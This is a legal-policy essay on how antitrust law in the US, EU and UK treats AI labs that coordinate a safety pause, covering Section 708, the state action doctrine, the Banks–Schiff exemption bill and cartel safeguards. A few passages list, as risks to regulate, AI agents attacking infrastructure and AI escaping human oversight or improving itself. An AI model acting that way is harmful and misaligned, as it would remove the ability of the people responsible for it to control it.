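Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to what a pause would need. According to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the government and the companies have to go through these steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He or a senior official then consults the companies. An official needs the Attorney General's approval to do so.
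2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a full transcript. Officials can close the meetings to the public to protect secrets.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
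4. A federal employee attends the meetings at which the companies carry out the agreement, and both antitrust agencies monitor it. The government can change or end it at any time, and it expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows these rules has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under state law. The defense also covers the talks that lead to an agreement, where a conditional pledge would otherwise create the most risk. The company must prove that it complied, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

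It is less clear whether a pause is the kind of agreement Congress had in mind. The section's title refers to preparedness programs and expanding production and supply, and past agreements were mostly meant to increase supplies, such as ships for military transport or medical supplies in 2020. But the text requires only that the agreement help provide for the national defense, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A pause after AI agents had attacked power companies could fit that definition. If an event had already damaged critical infrastructure, the President could also shorten the procedure.

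Section 708 remains in force without renewal by Congress. Most of the Act was set to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among the few provisions exempt from that deadline.

The labs depend on the President to start the process. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump said that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Unless he changes his mind or leaves office, the labs are unlikely to get this protection.

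### When a government's role protects companies

Companies do not need an antitrust exemption if the law itself makes them act alike. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent ceilings were a form of price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceilings without any agreement among the landlords. Similarly, if Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, every lab would wait without any agreement between them.

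Official encouragement gives much weaker protection. In the mid-1930s large oil companies bought up surplus gasoline in the Midwest to support its price, and they later argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. It said the buying programs would have had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had set out a formal way to obtain approval and the companies had not used it. Section 708 is a similar formal route today, so informal encouragement from the White House would be a poor substitute for using it.

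States can protect private agreements from antitrust law under the state action doctrine, which began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California had organized its raisin growers to limit how much of their crop reached the market, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not restrain a state acting as a government. When private companies set the terms, the state must make clear that it intends to replace competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), title insurers set joint rates that took effect unless the state objected. The Court held that the power to object was not enough, and that states which hardly checked the rates had not actively supervised them.

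Suppose California passed a law allowing large developers to agree on a waiting period between models. The agreement could well qualify for state-action immunity if a state office set the length of the wait, reviewed each lab's reports and punished violations, but probably not if the labs chose the length and only sent the state a copy of the agreement. The effect on customers in other states would not necessarily defeat the immunity, since the Supreme Court upheld California's raisin program in *Parker v. Brown* even though most of the raisins were shipped out of state. Congress could still override the state's law.

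Companies may also lobby together for restrictions that would benefit them. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). In *Noerr*, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, OpenAI and Anthropic can jointly support an employees' letter asking the government for tools to pace AI. They could also draft a bill imposing a pause on themselves and everyone else.

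The developers could not jointly stop training in the meantime to put pressure on Congress. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, Washington lawyers boycotted to get the city to pass a law raising their fees, and that goal did not protect the boycott. Lobbying can also count against a company in a later case, because under *Pennington* judges may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct. The *Buist* plaintiffs could not win damages for the July letter, but they might be able to show it to a jury.

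### Carmakers, truck makers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator. Their new cars would meet emissions limits looser than the existing federal ones but stricter than those the Trump administration was planning. Within weeks the Justice Department wrote to all four, asking whether they had violated antitrust law by agreeing with each other. Makan Delrahim, who ran its Antitrust Division, argued that popular aims did not excuse anticompetitive agreements. John Elias, a lawyer in the division, later testified that its leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case.

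The carmakers' best argument was that each had dealt with California, not with its competitors. When California formalized the deal later in 2020, it signed a separate agreement with each company. The state action doctrine would have been less certain to help them, since they had agreed to limits that no statute required. No court considered either argument.

In 2023 leading truck and engine makers and their trade association signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the same regulator. California gave them more notice of new rules and relaxed some pollution limits, and in return they promised to follow its zero-emission truck rules even if a court struck those rules down. In June 2025 Congress and the President withdrew the federal permission that California needed to enforce the rules. That August the FTC closed an antitrust inquiry into the partnership after Daimler, International, Paccar,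 Volvo and the association disavowed it and promised not to make similar agreements.

The truck makers' promise was riskier because it did not depend on a valid law. A company can obey a regulation without any agreement with its rivals, but if competitors together sign a promise to keep behaving the same way after the regulation is gone, they may be making that promise to each other. Labs would create the same problem if they all signed a pledge to observe a waiting period whether or not California's law survived in court. Separate contracts between each lab and the state, on terms the state sets, would be safer.

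Neither inquiry found that anyone had broken the law. But the FTC got four of the largest truck makers to abandon a deal with a state government without having to prove its case, which suggests that a state's signature may do little to reassure a lab's lawyers when the federal government opposes the policy.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four defendants signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for his AI company, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Trump himself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

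- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

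The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

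For antitrust purposes, the President's signature adds little. The accord does not order the companies to do anything, so they cannot argue that the law required them to act alike. A White House signing also does not replace the public notice, transcripts and written findings that Section 708 requires. If the companies used the accord to restrain competition, about the best defense available to them would be the one that failed for the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

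The four layers carry little risk, because each company controls and audits its own models and none promises to go slower. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. As with the working group in *Buist*, the risk depends on whether they discuss testing or pace. Because Nvidia is also a member, a court could find a boycott if the members reached an understanding that it would not sell chips to labs outside the accord.

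Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. If officials attended the meetings and kept records, it would be harder to suspect a secret deal, but they could not grant immunity without a statute. While Trump is in office, federal enforcers are unlikely to challenge a document he signed. The next president takes over in January 2029, however, and the new administration could still bring criminal antitrust charges, for which the government generally has five years. Private plaintiffs have four years to sue and do not need the government's approval.

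### The European and British routes

In the EU, an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and to prove it if someone challenges them.

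The claim that a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone helps plaintiffs in an American court, but it could help developers show under Article 101(3) that a joint slowdown is indispensable. The sustainability chapter of the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, says that a company might hold back from a costly improvement because rivals would take advantage of it. It also says that rivals may stop competing for a limited period if this does not harm later competition. Both points would support a short pause more strongly than an indefinite one.

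The chapter defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so AI safety might qualify. It offers a kind of safe harbor for sustainability standards if, among other things, the process is open, nobody has to join, and members may go beyond the standard. The standard must also either cover no more than 20% of the market or cause no significant rise in price or fall in quality. A common testing method could meet these conditions. A pause among the leading labs would cover more than 20% of the market and leave customers with worse models than they would otherwise have.

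Another provision of the guidelines might eventually matter more. Under it, Article 101 does not cover agreements that only ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a signatory has not fully implemented the treaty. No treaty limits the pace of AI development. If governments concluded one, labs could agree to comply with it in Europe before every signatory had fully implemented it.

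Companies with a new question can ask the Commission for informal guidance. In July 2025 it published its first letters under the current procedure, including one on a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment jointly. A letter does not bind national courts, so a customer could still sue.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers more certainty, but only for environmental agreements. Under its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, companies can discuss a planned agreement with its staff. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies resolve those it raises, it will not fine them for carrying out the agreement. In early 2024 it told the conservation charity WWF-UK that it did not expect to act against a plan for supermarkets to press their suppliers to set climate targets. AI labs would find this process useful because they could get an answer before committing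 themselves, but a pause to prevent an AI catastrophe would fall outside the guidance unless the CMA extended it. Even then, customers could claim damages in court.

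## Proposed exemptions for safety coordination, and the case against them

No existing antitrust protection fits a joint pause well. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest, but only the President can start the process it provides, so AI companies have asked for something new. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver". By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

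A narrow waiver would let labs discuss a danger without fear of an antitrust lawsuit, while a broad exemption would also let them agree to develop or sell less because of that danger. Most proposals fall between the two.

### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The mildest proposal would leave the statutes unchanged. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and early in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead wants the new guidance to include explicit safe harbors for AI safety research. In his June article, he also asked that it describe when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason.

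The FTC may be receptive. Ferguson, now its chairman, was a commissioner when it withdrew the old guidelines, and he dissented.

New guidance would probably do little for a pause, though. Abbott's proposed safe harbor excludes naked agreements on output, and the leading labs are too large to qualify for ICLE's. Guidance along those lines would clarify that labs can test models together but can't agree to pause. That would still be useful, because lawyers who know what is allowed can approve more of it. It would not prevent suits by subscribers or state attorneys general.

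For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts how antitrust law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. It did not name the experts or count their answers, but it reported that virtually none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that the agencies should explain how existing law applies. One expert wanted the agencies to reply promptly to companies that submit a specific plan, which would reassure the companies and set limits.

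Another preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it when technology changes. Companies might see that flexibility as a drawback, because a lab planning a project that will last several years can't count on a document that the next set of officials may withdraw, as happened in 2024.

### Changing the joint research statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research but excludes most of what a pause involves. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. Only a specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability, could trigger a restriction, and the labs would have to use a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

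Suppose a lab finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and three rivals have similar models in training. Under the amended statute, the four could file a notice, hold those models back for 60 days and publish their reasons. If a subscriber sued, the court would apply the rule of reason, and the labs would owe single damages if they lost.

The developers might still lose under *Professional Engineers* unless the amendment required courts to count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit. Congress would also have to decide who reviews the restriction, and a court would probably take longer than the 60 days.

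### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They call it a safe harbor, but it would take the conduct it covers out of antitrust liability altogether, which makes it an exemption. It applies to six kinds of AI security risk:

- A hostile state, such as China, steals, copies or deploys AI in a way that threatens national security.
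- AI substantially helps someone develop a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure.
- AI escapes the oversight or control of the people responsible for it.
- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- AI is open to unauthorized access that would create such a risk or benefit a hostile state.

The bill would let companies exchange information, help each other against these risks, and agree to reduce them by delaying or limiting "the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. It would therefore cover nearly every kind of pause the labs have discussed, probably including an open-ended agreement to pace development, as long as the labs named self-improvement as the risk.

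The sponsors hardly advertised this. Their announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions does not mention delays. It includes statements from 16 supporters, among them a Google executive, and none mentions a slowdown. Their support is good evidence that people want labs to share information about threats, but not that they want labs to be able to agree on a pause.

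To use the exemption for a pause, the labs would first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

If someone sued, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Under the bill, a purpose is "exclusive" if no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves other purposes. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause if the labs failed to meet that burden, or if the pause was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, an Attorney General might argue that a pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead.

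The bill uses the 2015 cybersecurity statute's definition of antitrust law, so the exemption would extend to Section 5 of the FTC Act and to consistent state antitrust laws. It would not affect European law, so an agreement that was exempt in the United States could still lead to a fine in the EU.

### How the text changed

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio had offered an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar text on July 13 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Record. Both versions exempted companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, but left some doubt about whether the delay itself was exempt. The bill introduced ten days later resolved this by also covering agreements.

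Supervision became weaker over the same five weeks. Latta's version required the labs to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and denied them immunity if either found that they were not acting in good faith or were otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Justice Department to go to court. Labs would prefer the bill because Latta's version could end their immunity if one agency changed its mind, though that version would have protected customers more.

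Congress has not enacted any of these texts. Gold reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and its House companion went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026).

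### Problems with a test of purpose

The Banks–Schiff exemption would be an affirmative defense, so defendants would have to raise and prove it. A judge can rarely decide from the complaint alone whether a company acted in good faith, so the labs would often have to hand over their emails before they could win. If the exemption raised a lab's chance of defeating the hypothetical $720 million claim from 95% to 99%, its expected loss would fall from $36 million to $7.2 million, but it might still face years of litigation.

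Proving an exclusive purpose would also be difficult because a joint pause saves money. If a finance department wrote a memo welcoming the savings, a plaintiff would argue that they were more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. A sincere lab could lose the exemption over one careless memo that a cynical lab's lawyers could have prevented.

The sponsors say the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but in the bill's text those prohibitions limit only the exemption for exchanging information. An agreement on prices would probably not be exempt anyway, because it isn't a way of reducing AI risk by delaying or limiting AI. It is less clear whether a boycott would be exempt. If the labs agreed not to sell their best models to a group of customers they considered dangerous, they would be limiting deployment, and the prohibition on boycotts would not apply.

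### The case against an exemption

Godoy reported that Ferguson was suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together because he thought they wanted barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic, and he noted that Trump would set the government's AI policy. The administration expressed the same suspicion with the term "moat-digging", which Law360 reported in October. Investors use "moat" for an advantage that keeps competitors out.

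A pause alone would not protect the leading labs well from competition, because if all four stopped for a year, a start-up that kept going would gain on them. Regulation alone can burden a small company, but the leading labs still have to compete with each other. If a pause were combined with regulation, the leading labs could agree to stop while the rules held back everyone else. Ferguson's objection is therefore strongest against the combination, and the labs could answer it by giving up the exemption if Congress set the pace of development by law.

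In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and try to show how the labs could structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman's statement that the work could begin without a waiver somewhat supports their view. Meserole's testimony that Frontier Model Forum members had not even discussed how to counter distillation is evidence against it, unless the members were using antitrust law as an excuse.

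An exemption would help show whether antitrust risk is what keeps companies from sharing threat information. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass concedes that information sharing between rivals can harm competition, but thinks the bill keeps that danger small.

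Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts distrust Congress more than they distrust the labs. One thought that a single statutory exemption was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another worried that it would lock in rules that reflected short-term politics or that technology might soon make obsolete. Exemptions are also hard to remove once an industry depends on them. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review the antitrust laws, recommended granting exemptions rarely and giving them an expiry date. The Banks–Schiff bill does not include an expiry date.

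These objections have less force against the information-sharing part of the bill, which is the part its supporters praise and is subject to the ban on price fixing and boycotts. Congress could pass that part without the exemption for agreements to delay. Labs could then warn each other about a dangerous capability, and each would decide for itself what to do, as in voluntary pausing. A lab might still continue after the warning, but customers would lose much less if the labs abused the exemption.

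### A legal duty to slow down

Congress could also require labs to slow down. Felstead considers a duty to stop at set capability thresholds the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, but the least likely in the near term. Like Berkeley's landlords, the labs would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements. Under the first three, developers would assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The other two would set limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement and begin a broader effort to pace frontier development. Labs can already do much of the work on the first three by themselves or through a standards body, at fairly low antitrust risk. Agreeing among themselves on the other two would be much riskier, so a law matters most for those.

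A law would also bind developers that refused to join a pact. A pact without a strong competitor would reduce the risk by less, and an exemption would not require that competitor to join.

One of the Chamber's experts wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to make their models safe. But these rules could become obsolete too. A 90-day wait might be far too short for one model and pointless for the next, so Congress would probably have to let an agency adjust it.

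Companies could also lobby for a limit that suits them, as *Noerr* allows. But they would have to make their case to legislators, and customers and smaller developers could argue against the limit, an opportunity they would not have with a private agreement.

### Telling a safety pause from a cartel

Under the Banks–Schiff bill, labs could send the Justice Department the same notice whether they were delaying a release mainly for safety or mainly for commercial reasons. Suppose four labs discover that their unreleased models could help a novice make a pathogen, and they agree to hold the models back for 90 days while they fix the fault. Four labs with the same models but mainly worried about the cost of chips could agree to the same delay, cite the same danger, do no extra safety work, and send the same notice.

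Conditions on the exemption could help tell the two groups apart if they were easy for the first group to accept and hard for the second.

| Condition | Cost to the genuine pause | Cost to the disguised cartel |
|---|---|---|
| A government observer attends every meeting | Delay, and a hostile government might not send anyone | High, because members would have to discuss their real aims elsewhere |
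| The labs publish the terms and reasons | Low, if they can withhold dangerous technical details | High, because scientists and customers could challenge the reasons |
| The agreement expires unless renewed | Low, if the labs can show that the danger remains | High, because members need a new justification each time |
| No talks about prices or customers | Almost none | Low, because holding back models can raise profits without such talks |
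| Any developer may join | Low, and wider membership reduces the risk further | Low, because a cartel also gains when outsiders join |

A ban on price talks is worth having, but the sponsors are wrong to emphasize it when the agreement is to produce less. The companies in the German diesel case broke the law without fixing prices.

Open membership helps prevent a boycott, since a small developer could not be shut out of shared tests. It does not expose an output cartel, because a cartel benefits from including every rival that might take its customers. To expose one, the labs would have to admit people who don't profit from a pause, such as business customers and independent scientists.

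An expiry date also makes a cartel less stable. In the two-lab example, only the profits from future restraint keep a lab from cheating. If both labs know the pact is in its last quarter, they have no such profits to lose, so both cheat. With quarterly renewal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rival that responds after one quarter, restraint pays only if the chance of renewal is at least 62%.

Labs that fear a disaster enough would not cheat even in the last quarter, as in the earlier example where racing carried an expected loss of 6. A short expiry date with uncertain renewal therefore weakens a pact based on profit more than one based on fear of disaster. But if each lab would bear less than 5 of that loss, because most of the victims would be other people, each would again gain by racing alone, and even a well-meant pause would need outside enforcement.

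An exemption could require labs to spend the extra profit from a joint slowdown on additional safety research. None of the congressional texts includes this condition, but it could be more effective than any of the conditions above. In the earlier example, the slowdown raised the two labs' combined profit by 8 per period. If they had to spend at least 8 more per period on safety research, a cartel would gain nothing, while labs that paused for safety would do the research that makes the pause worthwhile. An auditor would have to estimate the savings and make sure the labs did not relabel ordinary research as safety work.

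The last row of the table below adds this spending rule and the three most useful conditions to the Banks–Schiff bill.

| Proposal | Who supervises | Genuine safety pause | Disguised cartel | Conditions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance that excludes output agreements | The agencies, which can still sue | Not protected, though joint testing is | Not protected | None needed, because it does not cover pauses |
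| Joint research statute amended to allow safety restrictions | A reviewer that Congress would have to choose | Rule of reason and single damages | Loses protection if it can't show a specific danger | Expiry date, and probably published terms |
| Latta's amendment | The Attorney General and the FTC | Talks protected, but the pact itself may not be | Either agency can end its protection | Ban on price fixing and boycotts, for information sharing only |
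| Banks–Schiff bill | The Attorney General, through the courts | Exempt if the labs give notice and can prove their purpose | May pass if its internal records look sincere | Ban on price fixing and boycotts, for information sharing only |
| Legal duty to slow down | Whichever agency the law names | Needs no agreement | Can only lobby for a limit that suits it | Published terms, and others if Congress adds them |
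| Banks–Schiff bill with an observer, published terms, an expiry date and required safety spending | The Attorney General, an observer and the public | Exempt, with less secrecy and more paperwork | Gains little and has to justify itself repeatedly | All except open membership and a full ban on price and customer talks |
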